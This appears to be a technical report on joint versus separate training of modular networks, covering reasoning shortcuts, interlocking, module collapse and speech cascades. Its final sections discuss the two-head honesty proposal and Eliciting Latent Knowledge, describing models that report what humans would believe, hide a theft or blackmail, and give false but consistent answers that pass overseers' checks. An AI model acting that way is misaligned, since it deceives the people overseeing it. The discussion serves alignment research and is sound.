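A small example from Marconato and colleagues allows a direct comparison of several remedies. The training data has only two problems, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and one module reads each digit separately. The module can read 4 and 5 as any of the ten ordered pairs that add up to 9, and 3 and 2 as any of the six that add up to 5. This gives 60 maps, only one of them intended. The table shows how many still fit after each remedy.

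| Addition to training | Maps that still fit |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Reconstruct each image from its reported digit | 36 |
| Also predict whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Label one image of a 4 | 6 |
| Also predict the product | 4 |
| Predict both the product and which digit is larger | 1 |
| Label one image of a 4 and one of a 3 | 1 |
| Add the problems 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |

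The counts assume that the module treats all images of the same digit alike, and that it fits every loss perfectly.

**Concept labels** are the most direct remedy. Here two labels are enough, because each also fixes the other digit in its sum. Takemura and colleagues prove that choosing among N maps takes at least log N labels, where the base of the logarithm is the number of possible answers to each label query. For 60 maps and ten digits this gives 1.8, so two labels is the minimum. But a network that reads the whole input at once could learn the labelled combinations correctly and still get the others wrong, so in the worst case every combination needs a label.

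Extra tasks help if they distinguish between concepts that the first task treats alike. In this example, also predicting the product doesn't rule out every unintended map, although Marconato and colleagues write that it does. Reading 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 still gives a sum of 9 and a product of 20, and swapping 2 and 3 also leaves their sum and product unchanged. Predicting which digit is larger removes these swaps. Each new task needs its own labels, though these often cost less than concept labels.

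**Reconstruction** adds a decoder that has to redraw each image from the reported digit. This rules out maps that merge two digits, because the decoder would receive the same input for both. It does not rule out maps that swap the names of two digits, as with the swapped words in the speech chain. Street scenes are also hard to redraw from a short list of concepts, because the list does not describe the background.

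**Prototypes** make better use of a few labels. The network turns an image x into a vector z, and the prototype for a concept is the average vector of its labelled examples. The probability of concept c is

p(c | x) = exp(−|z − z_c|²) / Σⱼ exp(−|z − zⱼ|²)

where z_c is the prototype for c and the sum covers all the concepts it competes with. If the squared distances to two prototypes are 1 and 3, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. In an ordinary network, an unlabelled image affects training only through the rules. With prototypes, the update also depends on which labelled examples the image resembles.

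With one labelled example per concept, Andolfi and Giunchiglia raised DeepProbLog's F1 score on the digits from 4% to 96%. On Kand-Logic, a task about coloured shapes, the concept score rose from 25% to 94%.

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) combines prototypes with a stored list of concept combinations that satisfy the rules. For two digits that sum to 10, the list could contain (1, 9), (2, 8) and so on. Training moves the network towards the combinations that best match the prototypes. Digit accuracy on MNIST-EvenOdd was 96%, compared with 27% for an earlier method that searched the valid combinations without prototypes. The new method's label accuracy was within one standard deviation of Andolfi and Giunchiglia's.

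Another test used small Sudoku boards, labeled only as valid or invalid. Digit accuracy rose from 32% to 99%. The low starting figure is not surprising, because renaming all four digits never makes a valid board invalid. A network that picked one of the 24 possible namings at random would get 25% of the digits right on average. More boards could not fix this without some information about what each digit looks like.

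Marconato and colleagues summarise how well the remedies have worked in published tests. "Yes" means that a remedy removed every shortcut.

| Remedy | Digit arithmetic | Driving (BDD-OIA) |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | yes | no |
| Several tasks | yes | not tested |
| Reconstruction | yes | not tested |
| Prototypes | yes | no |
| Spreading predictions across concepts | not tested | no |

The success of reconstruction on digits must depend on the dataset, since reconstruction leaves 36 maps in the example above. A "no" also doesn't rule out partial progress. Andolfi and Giunchiglia report significant improvements on the driving data with prototypes, though some shortcuts remained. None of the remedies tested on real driving images solved the problem completely, so success on digits is weak evidence that a method will work on such images. One likely reason is that prototypes need images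 of the same concept to form a clear cluster, which is easier for a handwritten 4 than for a pedestrian in traffic.

### Models that report their uncertainty

If several concept maps fit equally well and no more labels are available, the system can at least report uncertainty about which is right. Ordinary neuro-symbolic systems tend instead to learn one map and assign it very high confidence.

In the XOR task, the labels don't determine whether an image pair with differing bits shows (1, 0) or (0, 1), so a well-calibrated system would give each a probability of 0.5. To do this, it needs to represent that the bits differ. If it treated them as independent, with a probability of 0.5 for each bit, it would also give (0, 0) and (1, 1) a probability of 0.25 each. Those pairs have the wrong label, so the system would be right only half the time.

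A method called bears does this by training several concept networks and averaging their predictions. A loss term pushes the networks toward different shortcuts, since networks trained separately might all learn the same one. In the driving example, their predictions would differ for pedestrians and red lights but match for green lights. Five to ten networks are usually enough. People can then label the concepts where the predictions differ, which Marconato and colleagues say reduces the number of labels needed.

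Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, get a similar result from a single network. They find the relabellings that leave the rules' output unchanged, apply each one to the network's predictions, and average the results. Suppose the network gives (1, 0) a probability of 0.98 and (0, 1) a probability of 0.01. Averaging over the XOR swap gives each 0.495, and the probability of the correct label stays at 0.99. They report that on digit tasks this matched confidence to accuracy better than an ensemble trained to be diverse.

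This averaging covers only reversible relabellings. A network that reports both pedestrians and red lights as red lights has lost the distinction between them, so no reversible relabelling can describe its error. In Xu's digit experiment, symmetries of the same general kind as reversible relabellings accounted for only about 70% of the observed shortcuts, so averaging over them would probably miss some of the uncertainty.

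Finding the right symmetries can also be difficult. Xu shows this with a task about objects that have a colour, shape, material and size. Symmetries failed to explain 90.91% of the pairs of valid solutions when all four properties had to share one list of values, but 0% when each property had its own list.

### Neural module networks

A neural module network answers a question by connecting small trained networks, each named after a step of reasoning. For "How many black dogs are there?", one module is meant to find the dogs, another to keep only the black ones, and a third to count them. Training on answers alone does not determine how the modules divide this work, so the layout may not show how the network reached its answer. The first module could find only the black dogs, leaving the second nothing to remove, and the count would still be right.

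Two of the remedies for reasoning shortcuts should also make modules more likely to do their named jobs. One is to add an intermediate loss that trains the modules on the correct intermediate outputs, like the concept labels above. The other is to use less flexible modules, which limits what the network can learn. A counting module with many parameters can learn to turn almost any pattern from the earlier modules into the right number. If it only adds up the probabilities it receives, the earlier modules have to assign probabilities that total about 2 when there are two black dogs. They could still pick the wrong two objects, so a simpler counter rules out some shortcuts but does not replace the labels.

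## When is it better to train the modules separately?

The remedies so far keep joint training but limit how it can change the modules. Engineers can instead drop the coupled loss and train each module separately. This makes the most sense when labels for the interface are easy to get and when someone will later want to replace one module without retraining the rest.

### Problems that are too hard to learn whole

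The extreme case for separate training is Langford's encryption example, in which the whole problem is hopeless but each logic gate is easy to learn. The obstacle is computing time rather than a lack of data. With a 128-bit key, two encrypted blocks and their plain text almost certainly determine the key, because a wrong key is very unlikely to fit both. But finding the right key among 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities would take far too long.

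*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives a more general reason to think that data is not the main obstacle. It considers a chain that applies the same unknown step M times, and a learner that receives only the final result. The paper bounds the chain's Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that even an ideal learner may make in the worst case. If a single step has dimension d, the bound for the whole chain is

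constant × d · log(M·d)

With d = 10, lengthening the chain from 10 steps to 1,000 only doubles this bound. It can therefore be possible to learn what the chain outputs from final answers alone. But the bound does not limit computing time, and a chain with correct outputs may still contain the wrong steps, as with reasoning shortcuts.

Most practical problems are also much easier for gradient descent than encryption. Cipher designers make sure that a nearly correct key is no better than a random one. But a slightly better speech recogniser usually makes the final command slightly more accurate, so gradient descent can improve the recogniser in small steps.

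### Joint training can fail on easy tasks

*Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) found that joint training can fail even when each module's task is simple. Glasmachers stacked copies of a tiny module that receives one of ten symbols, compresses it to four numbers and must output the same symbol. One module learned this easily. When he trained a stack on its final output alone, each extra module made training take roughly ten times as long. With five modules, eight of ten runs had not succeeded after a billion gradient computations, although the stack had fewer than 500 parameters.

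Glasmachers then put the same modules on top of a network for recognising handwritten digits, which was about 99.3% accurate by itself. With two extra modules, only three of ten runs learned to recognise all the digits. With four, none of the layers learned anything, and starting from a well-trained digit network did not help. He explains that the gradient for each module passes through all the later modules, so it is of little use while they are still random. Each module could learn once the others were trained and frozen.

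The design of these modules probably made the problem worse. Each one contains a sigmoid, whose slope is never more than 0.25, so four in a row shrink a gradient to 0.4% of its size or less unless large weights compensate. Langford also warns that derivatives can fall to zero quickly in deep circuits. Many current networks have skip connections that carry the gradient past some layers, and engineers routinely train these networks with far more layers than Glasmachers used.

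In another experiment by Glasmachers, joint training often failed for a reason other than vanishing gradients. A robot on a small grid had to choose five moves in advance. One module, the world model, predicted where each move would lead, and another used the predictions to choose the moves. Trained together, the modules solved the task in 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, the robot learned to turn on the spot, which avoids penalties but never reaches the goal.

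The two modules controlled each other's training data. The world model learned only about moves that the robot tried, and the robot mostly tried moves with good predicted results. Training the world model first, on random moves, removed the problem. This may not scale, since random moves explore a large world slowly. Glasmachers also calls his examples somewhat contrived, and they are arguments against joint training from random parameters but not against fine-tuning modules that already work.

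### How modules lock each other into a poor choice

A text selector and a predictor can get stuck in much the same way. The selector picks one sentence from a document, and the predictor classifies the document from that sentence alone. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls the problem interlocking and illustrates it with a payoff table for a two-sentence document. The version below shows losses, so lower is better.

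| | Predictor specialised in sentence 1 | Predictor specialised in sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

Sentence 1 is more informative, so the best outcome is a loss of 1. But suppose the selector starts with sentence 2 and the predictor adapts to it, for a loss of 2. The loss rises to 10 if only the selector changes and to 20 if only the predictor does. Neither module can improve the result alone, so both stay where they are.

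With the same numbers, suppose the selector picks sentence 1 at random with probability π, and otherwise picks sentence 2. The average loss is 2 + 8π with a predictor specialised in sentence 2, and 20 − 19π with one specialised in sentence 1. If the predictor always adapts to the selector, the loss is the smaller of the two. It rises from 2 at π = 0 to about 7.3 at π = 2/3, then falls to 1 at π = 1. Gradient descent therefore moves a selector that starts with π below 2/3 towards sentence 2, the worse choice.

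The paper proves more generally that when the predictor adapts fully, the loss is a concave function of the selector's probabilities. Its low points are therefore at the ends, where the selector always makes the same choice.

A predictor that used both sentences well would remove the trap in this example, because the loss would be π + 2(1 − π), which falls steadily as π rises. Joint training is unlikely to produce such a predictor, because the predictor learns only from the sentences it receives. Pretraining the predictor on complete documents does not solve interlocking, according to the paper, although an earlier method did pretrain its predictor.

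A2R, the paper's remedy for interlocking, keeps joint training but adds a second predictor that reads a weighted mixture of all the sentences. The selector learns to reduce the losses of both predictors and the gap between them. Engineers discard the extra predictor after training. On two artificial and two real datasets, A2R greatly reduced interlocking and chose text that agreed better with human judgements. Training the selector separately would avoid interlocking entirely, but people would first have to mark the right sentences.

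### Routers that use only a few modules

In a routing network, a router decides which module should process each input. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues, 2019) describes how the router can come to use only one or two modules, a failure known as module collapse. In the paper's example, the data points lie along two lines, and each module can learn one line. One module happens to start closest to the data, so the router sends it nearly everything. That module improves by learning a compromise between the two lines, while the others get almost no training and look even worse by comparison.

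Early training is especially difficult because the router has to choose among modules that are still close to random. Rosenbaum and colleagues found that lowering the router's learning rate helped, but not always.

Module collapse differs from the collapse that agreement losses cause because it does not produce an especially low loss. *Modular Networks* (Kirsch, Kunze and Barber, 2018) reports that a collapsed system fits the data worse than one that uses its modules properly. The collapsed system is stuck at a poor solution, like the selector and predictor that were stuck at a loss of 2, rather than at a shortcut.

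Kirsch and colleagues avoid this by alternating between two steps:

1. For some of the examples, sample several choices of module and keep the one that best explains the correct output.
2. Hold those choices fixed while taking many gradient steps on the modules and on the controller, their name for the router.

With this method, a language model that chose one of 15 modules for each word had a perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, of 229.7. Training with REINFORCE gave 240.8, and a model with one fixed module gave 247.4. Choosing three of the 15 modules gave 246.5, which was worse than the 241.3 for three fixed modules. On small photographs, choosing modules improved accuracy on the training images but not on new ones.

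The method separates the router's choices from the training of the modules but keeps the shared objective. It is a compromise between joint and separate training, like the order that Glasmachers recommends for the robot.

### Replacing one module

Modules that have adapted to each other are also harder to maintain, because improving one can make the whole system worse. In the two-parameter system at the start of the report, joint training ended with w = 0.56 and v = 1.79. The first module made its output too small, and the second compensated. Suppose an engineer replaces the first module with a perfect one, with w = 1. The final output becomes 1.79 instead of 1, and the loss rises from zero to 0.62.

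In *Towards Modular Machine Learning Pipelines*, Modi, Kaur and colleagues point out that dividing a problem into components does not ensure that the components stay separate during training. They call this problem coupling. To remove it, they add penalties called modularity regularisers during training. They report that engineers can then train the components independently.

*LegoNN* (Dalmia, Okhonko and colleagues, 2022) tested directly whether modules could be exchanged. Each system has an encoder and a decoder, and the interface between them is a sequence of probabilities over a fixed vocabulary of word pieces. An intermediate loss compares these probabilities with the correct output text, so in translation the encoder produces a rough translation that the decoder improves. This needs no extra labels, because both modules are trained on the same correct translation.

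English–German translators trained with and without the intermediate loss both scored 29.2 BLEU. But when each encoder was replaced with one from another training run, without any retraining, the system with the intermediate loss scored 28.7, and the one without it scored 0.0.

Gradients from the decoder reached the encoder in both versions, so exchangeable modules do not need separate training as long as something fixes the meaning of the interface. Fixing it lowered translation performance slightly. The best exchangeable system scored an average of 27.5 over several test sets, compared with 28.3 for an ordinary one. Speech recognition performance was almost unaffected.

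Dalmia and colleagues also blocked the gradient at the interface by passing on only a ranked list of word pieces. This lowered the translation score further, to 26.9, but barely changed speech recognition. The benefit of joint training may depend on how easily the task can be split between modules. In speech recognition, an encoder can identify most words before a later module revises them, but the choice of a word in a translation often depends on the rest of the sentence.

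Exchangeable modules let engineers reuse work from other projects. In the table, the decoder comes from a German–English translator, and the encoder comes from the new task. The three-module recogniser also has a pronunciation module trained on TED talks. The middle column shows the assembled systems before any further training.

| Task | Ordinary system | Assembled from modules | After joint fine-tuning |
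|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian–English translation (BLEU, higher is better) | 34.0 | 35.0 | 35.5 |
| Parliament speeches, two modules (WER, lower is better) | 18.4 | 18.4 | 16.1 |
| Parliament speeches, three modules (WER, lower is better) | 18.4 | 19.0 | 14.8 |

The reused decoder was trained on far more text than the Romanian data contained, which probably explains why the assembled translator beat the ordinary one. Joint fine-tuning improved all three systems, most where the modules came from the most varied sources. But Dalmia and colleagues do not report whether the modules could still be swapped afterwards.

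### Separate modules can also get worse together

Separate training does not guarantee that a better module makes a better system. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, define a self-defeating improvement as one that lowers a module's own error but raises the error of a later module, even after engineers retrain the later module. Retraining rules out the simple mismatch in the two-parameter example. They divide the later module's avoidable error into three parts:

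avoidable error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

Upstream error comes from information that the earlier module does not pass on. Approximation error arises when the later module is too simple to use what it receives, and estimation error arises when it has too little data to learn how to use it. Improving the earlier module can increase any of these errors.

Wu and colleagues' main example is a system for self-driving cars. A depth module compares the images from two cameras and estimates the disparity, which is how far each point shifts between them. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones. Two detectors then use these estimates to find cars and pedestrians. They trained an improved depth module directly on disparity, which lowered its average error from 1.28 to 1.21. Within 20 metres the error fell from 1.32 to 1.21, but farther away it rose from about 1.1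 to 1.2.

They retrained two types of detector with each depth module. The scores below are average precision, where higher is better.

| Detector | Original depth module | Improved depth module |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN, trained on nearby people only | 30.5 | 34.2 |
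| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet, trained on nearby people only | 44.1 | 46.1 |

Most cars were far away, where the improved module was less accurate, so the car detectors lost information they needed. The pedestrian test covered only people within 20 metres, where the depth estimates had improved, but detection still got worse. Wu and colleagues attribute this to noisy images of distant pedestrians in the training data, which made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. Training on nearby people turned the drop into a gain, although the original combination still scored slightly higher than the others for Point-RCNN, at 34.4.

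Joint training could have fitted the depth module to the distances that mattered for the detectors. Wu and colleagues accept that sending the error back can resolve some of these cases, but note that two later modules may need different outputs from the same earlier one. Joint training may also be impractical, for example when a cloud provider owns one of the modules, or when one team retrains its module every few hours while another takes months. In a large company, thousands of later modules can depend on one earlier module, and nobody may know how to weight their errors against each other.

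### How well do cascades perform now?

Engineers might accept these difficulties if joint training made systems much more accurate. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* compares speech language models with cascades in which the recogniser Whisper transcribes speech for a text-only language model. The comparison shows whether a pipeline of separately trained modules is still competitive, but it does not isolate the effect of joint training, because the speech models also work without a transcript.

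The table gives accuracy in quiet conditions, in percent. The cascade uses Whisper-large and the language model Qwen2.5-7B.

| Task | Cascade | Ultravox | Qwen2-Audio | Phi-4-Multimodal | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 85.0 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 81.5 | 83.6 |
| Sentiment | 88.5 | 85.3 | 82.2 | 82.0 | 89.7 |
| Common sense | 79.3 | 70.5 | 62.8 | 61.1 | 80.2 |
| Emotion | 51.8 | 39.8 | 43.6 | 30.2 | 51.9 |
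| Sarcasm | 60.0 | 57.7 | 52.8 | 61.0 | 68.1 |

These scores mix the effect of the audio with the quality of the language model. The study therefore also built cascades around the same language models that the three open speech models contain. It measured how often each pair gave the same answer, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ measures how much two systems agree beyond chance. If they agree on 95% of questions and would agree on 25% by chance, κ is 0.93, which was the value for Ultravox and its matched cascade on news topics. On common sense, κ was 0.78 for that pair and 0.65 for Ultravox and the unmatched cascade. The matched pair's error rates on common sense did not differ significantly, so much of Ultravox's apparent disadvantage there came from its language model.

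When Ultravox and its cascade both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. In 81% of these cases the transcript was correct, so the language model had misclassified accurate text.

Qwen2-Audio was the exception. Its agreement with its matched cascade ranged from 0.54 to 0.85 on tasks that a transcript can answer, and matching the language model hardly raised it. On sarcasm, κ was only 0.05. Qwen2-Audio does seem to process speech differently from the cascade, but its sarcasm score was barely above chance, so the difference brought no visible benefit.

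The study also tested for an internal transcript by removing the directions in each model's hidden vectors that predict text. Accuracy fell to nearly zero for both Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. Removing the same number of random directions lowered Ultravox's accuracy by only 4.0 percentage points on news topics, but by 11.8 on common sense. The result is weaker evidence of a transcript than it seems, because guessing among four news topics would give about 25%. A score near zero means that the models had stopped giving usable answers, and they may have lost the ability to write text as well as to transcribe speech.

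The cascade had a clear advantage in noise. With background voices as loud as the speaker, it lost 0.5–4.2 percentage points across the tasks that can be answered from a transcript. The speech models' losses were larger on sentiment and common sense, at 3.9–12.7 points. Gemini's accuracy on sentiment fell from 90.4% to 80.2%, taking it from 2.0 points ahead of the cascade to 5.6 points behind.

Whisper may explain most of this result, since it was trained on 680,000 hours of varied recordings. The tests also used synthetic speech and older models. Jung and Choi found the opposite in Korean tests, where an audio model beat the cascades in heavy noise. So neither design is reliably better in noise, and the choice of recogniser may matter more than whether the system uses a transcript.

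### What separate training can lose

The strongest argument against separate training is that a module may discard information that a later one needs. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning* by splitting an image classifier into modules and training each one to classify the images by itself, with no gradient passing between them. The test error was 7.4% when the whole network was trained jointly, 10.3% with two separately trained modules and 24.6% with sixteen.

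The separately trained early modules were better at classification than the same layers in the jointly trained network. But they kept only the information that helped their own small classifiers, and the later modules could not recover the rest. In the jointly trained network, the early layers kept more information about the image, and the later layers gradually discarded what was irrelevant.

Wang and colleagues therefore changed the loss for each separate module to

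L = −λ₁ I(h, x) − λ₂ I(h, y)

where h is the module's output, x is the image and y is its label. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In practice, a small decoder tries to rebuild the image from h, and a small classifier tries to predict the label. The first term rewards a module for keeping information it cannot yet use. With this loss, separate modules came close to the accuracy of joint training while using 40% or less of the memory. When λ₁ was close to zero, accuracy fell sharply.

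Each of these modules had to solve the whole task, so none had a distinct job. A speech recogniser has a target that its designers chose with the next module in mind, so it should lose less of the information that module needs. But it will still lose whatever the designers left out of the target. For example, the transcript of "That's just great" is the same whether the speaker was pleased or sarcastic, so more training on correct transcripts won't make the recogniser preserve the difference.

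Giving a model direct access to the audio does not automatically solve this. In the table above, only Gemini was clearly better than the cascade at detecting sarcasm, by about 8 points, and no model was clearly better at recognising emotion. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* found that pitch and loudness were still partly readable inside Ultravox, but removing them lowered the model's accuracy on emotion and sarcasm by only 3–4 points. The paper's proposed remedies include training on pairs of recordings with the same words but different tones, so that the model cannot succeed from the words alone.

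Engineers could instead keep the modules and choose a richer interface. Dalmia and colleagues point out that sound units learned from recordings can preserve tone and emotion as well as words. But a module trained only on text cannot take these units as input, so engineers could no longer swap in an ordinary language model.

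## Can a consistency loss make a model answer questions honestly?

Separate training needs correct labels, but people cannot check the answers to some questions about an AI system, such as whether a camera feed that looks normal is genuine. In 2021 two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, worked on a consistency loss for such cases.

*Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (Christiano, 2021) considers a model that receives recent video and answers questions about what happens next, such as "Will Alice take the train home tonight?" People provide the training answers. Inside the model, a world model infers what is happening, and a head turns the result into an answer. Two different heads would fit the training answers.

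- **f+** translates the world model's conclusions into English.
- **f−** looks up what the world model predicts a person would answer.

The two heads, f+ and f−, agree whenever people get the answers right. If the world model predicts that someone will blackmail Alice and that nobody will notice, f+ reports the blackmail, while f− reports that all is well. "Honest" here means answering as f+ does.

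Christiano gives two reasons why training might produce f− instead. First, the world model already contains a model of people, so f− only has to point to the right part of it, while f+ needs a dictionary between the world model's internal terms and English. If training favours simple solutions, it therefore favours f−. Second, whenever people make mistakes in the training answers, f− reproduces them and gets a lower loss than f+.

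### Two heads that have to agree

Christiano's proposal gives the model both heads and divides its parameters into two groups. θ1 holds the heads and part of the world model, and θ2 holds the rest, including the model of people. Hubinger (2021), in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, writes the intended solution in pseudocode, shown here with simpler names:

```
def model(x, q):
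    world = world_model(people=θ2)
    facts = deduction(world(x))
    return f_plus(q, facts), f_minus(q, facts)
```

Here x is the video and q is the question. The argument treats training as a random draw in three steps.

1. Draw θ1 at random, with simple settings more likely than complex ones.
2. Draw θ2 in the same way, again and again, until the two heads agree on every training question.
3. Keep the result if it fits the training answers. Otherwise start over.

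This would take far too long to run on a real network. It is a way to calculate which solution training would favor. Christiano hoped that gradient descent could approximate it by updating the two groups in turn.

In this calculation, a setting with probability 2⁻ⁿ has a complexity of n bits. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely models of people, so each has a complexity of 10 bits. If only eight of them make the heads agree, the repeated draws discard the others. Each of the eight then has a probability of 1/8 and a complexity of 3 bits, so the agreement condition has reduced its complexity by 7 bits.

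Two copies of f− agree whatever θ2 contains, so the condition doesn't reduce the number of bits they need. But f+ and f− agree only if the modelled people use English correctly, which randomly drawn people would almost never do. The condition therefore greatly reduces the number of bits the honest solution needs. The table uses Christiano's illustrative figures, with N bits for the world model.

| Solution | Cost of heads | Saving from agreement | Total |
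|---|---|---|---|
| f+ alone | 10,000 | none | N + 10,000 |
| f− alone | 1,000 | none | N + 1,000 |
| f+ and f−, required to agree | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |

The saving of 10,000 bits rests on an assumption, that a random model of people is as unlikely to use English correctly as a random head is. Hubinger states the requirement more generally. If C is complexity in bits, W is the complete world model and S is the saving, the honest solution costs

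C(W) + C(f−) + C(f+) − S

and f− alone costs C(W) + C(f−). The honest solution can compete only if S is at least C(f+). Hubinger estimates S as the complexity of the simplest model of people that makes the heads agree. The hope is that the agreement condition settles how the modelled people use language, and that this is the same information f+ contains.

At best this produces a tie. Christiano therefore adds a more careful labelling process, in which people use extra footage, more witnesses and AI assistance to find cases where the ordinary labels are wrong. The heads still have to agree only on questions where the ordinary labels are right, but the first head must also answer the corrected cases correctly, and a head that predicts the ordinary labels gets those wrong.

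A head that predicts the careful labels would still fit, but Christiano assumes that it takes 2,000 bits because the careful process is harder to simulate. Two such heads then take N + 2,000 bits, while f+ paired with the ordinary f− takes N + 1,000 and is favored. He calls these assumptions "somewhat-heroic".

### How the condition can favour the wrong solution

A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that if the two heads have to be identical, the procedure amounts to drawing one head and copying it. Hubinger replied that θ1 and θ2 are not the parameters of separate heads, since both contribute to both answers. θ1 can leave out part of the calculation, and θ2 then has to supply it in whatever way makes the heads equal. In the intended solution, the missing part is the model of people.

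The reply answers the objection but also shows the proposal's main weakness. θ1 can impose almost any condition on θ2, including conditions that don't help f+, and is penalized only for stating it.

For example, a solution that uses only f− could leave θ2 to specify the entire world model and require that model to be logically consistent. Most random world models are not, so this condition also saves bits. The honest solution can impose the same condition as well as its own, but the two savings may overlap. If consistency already determines part of how the modelled people use language, agreement between the heads might save only 6,000 more bits instead of 10,000. f+ would then take 4,000 more bits to specify than it saves, and the solution that uses only f− would need fewer bits overall.

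An even stronger condition requires θ2 to predict one part of each training input from another part. A world model that can do this must already contain most of what it needs, probably including natural language, so agreement can save almost nothing more. Hubinger considers this probably the most damaging attack on the original proposal. The attack works because the condition applies to the training data and so leaks information about that data.

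His fix is to require agreement on every possible input, not just the training questions. But people would get many of those inputs wrong, and f+ and f− should differ on them. The model therefore needs a check for whether a person would understand the question, and the heads have to agree only when the check passes.

The check creates a new shortcut, which Hubinger calls "rocks for brains", because it relies on the model of people in θ2. If θ2 describes people who understand nothing, the check never passes and the heads never have to agree, a failure similar to the collapse of an agreement loss. Such people would not fit the training answers, but they are a very simple way to meet the condition, so the saving from meeting it is now small. Hubinger calls the problem "basically fatal" to the repaired version unless someone can define the check without the model of people, perhaps as a list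 of basic facts that everyone gets right.

Training could also make agreement easier by changing how the system models the world. In Hubinger's example, a person might live for a million years, and it would be complicated to specify what that person would say. A world model in which people never choose to live that long doesn't have to specify this, and it still fits the training data, which contains no such case.

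Christiano had anticipated a problem like this and suggested a stop-gradient, which would treat f+ as fixed when training reduces the disagreement. Training would then no longer favor simplifying the world to give f+ easier questions. But he was "very uneasy" about the change because the calculation in bits no longer directly applies. Hubinger found a version of the random draw that imitates a stop-gradient, but it gave the intended solution only a factor-of-two advantage over this shortcut.

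Another difficulty is that the argument needs the model of people to end up in θ2, and training may not put it there. Christiano models the preference for simplicity as a penalty on the squared distance that parameters move. If the parameters have to move by a total of 1, the penalty is 1 when one group makes the whole change, but 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 when the two groups split it equally. Training would then spread the model of people across θ1 and θ2. Hubinger had no satisfactory solution, though he suggested using networks that can grow, with a penalty proportional to their size.

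Another reader doubted that f+ is well defined. A question such as "How should I design a chair?" has many true answers, and a head that always picked the one a person would choose might have to predict the person. Christiano answered that training could compare pairs of answers and penalise an answer only when it is clearly worse than the other. This seems reasonable for factual questions, which include most of the dangerous cases, like the blackmail.

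Neither post includes an experiment, so we don't know whether gradient descent behaves enough like the random draw for any of these calculations to matter.

### Consistency strategies for eliciting latent knowledge

Later that year, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem again in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using a different example. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One module, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show, and another, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal variables to answer questions like "Is the diamond still there?" If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, a reporter that works like f+ answers no, while one that works like f− answers yes, because a person watching the video would. *Eliciting latent knowledge* calls the first reporter the direct translator and the second the human simulator.

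Two of the report's strategies use consistency. One penalises reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator depends on the details of a single predictor. For instance, it might check for the diamond by testing whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal. If engineers rearrange the predictor's variables without changing the video it forecasts, the direct translator produces gibberish. The human simulator's answers stay the same because they depend only on the video. Like the two-head proposal, this strategy favours a solution that fits few world models.

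The counterexample is a human simulator that checks whether the predictor is the one it was trained with, and gives nonsense answers if it isn't. This simulator works with only one predictor, so it escapes the penalty. The check adds little complexity if the predictor has a short description. A simulation of physics might have one, since it applies the same few laws to an enormous number of atoms.

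The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* suggests rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. Two situations can look identical on camera even though the diamond is present in only one of them, and only a direct translator would answer differently for each. However, a reporter could presumably earn this reward by varying its answers for irrelevant reasons.

The other consistency strategy compares a reporter's answers across situations. Suppose two break-ins are nearly identical, but the edge of the fake picture is visible in only one. A human simulator reports tampering only in that one, and a person comparing the two answers might notice the inconsistency. If the reporter can't predict which situations people will compare, answering honestly may be the easiest way to stay consistent.

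The counterexample is a reporter that gives whatever answers pass the checks people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a false but consistent set of answers always exists. The computation needed to find one depends mostly on how people understand the world, not on the size of the predictor. For a large enough predictor, finding false answers could therefore take less computation than translating honestly. They describe this argument as far from conclusive, and think that some consistency check might still give the direct translator a large advantage.

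These counterexamples are hypothetical. The report rejects a strategy if it fails in any plausible case, so a rejected strategy might still work on real networks. None of the report's strategies met that standard, and Christiano put the chance that a solution exists at about 50%.

He wrote in his original post that almost none of its specific claims were likely to hold up in the long term. Neither he nor Hubinger seems to have said whether he still supports the two-head proposal, and ARC has since built its research agenda around other ideas.

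### Language models trained to agree with themselves

Nobody appears to have trained a large model with the two-head method, but engineers do train language models to be self-consistent. A single model answers related prompts, or the same prompt several times, and training makes its answers more alike. There are no separate modules, so the results apply to joint training only by analogy. But the loss has the same weakness, because it rewards agreement whether or not the answers are true.

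Google DeepMind researchers reported in 2025 that such training reduced sycophancy and jailbreaks in Gemini 2.5 Flash. A sycophantic model agrees with a user's opinion even when the opinion is wrong, and a jailbreak is added text that gets a model to fulfil a harmful request it would normally refuse. One method trained the model to respond to the altered prompt as it had responded to the plain one. Another trained its internal activations on the two prompts to match. The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally, but matching the responses worked better against jailbreaks.

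Suppose a model correctly names Canberra when someone asks for the capital of Australia, but says Sydney when the user adds "I think it's Sydney". Training can use the model's answer to the question without the user's opinion as a fixed target, which replaces Sydney with Canberra. But if that answer is wrong, training spreads the error to every version of the prompt.

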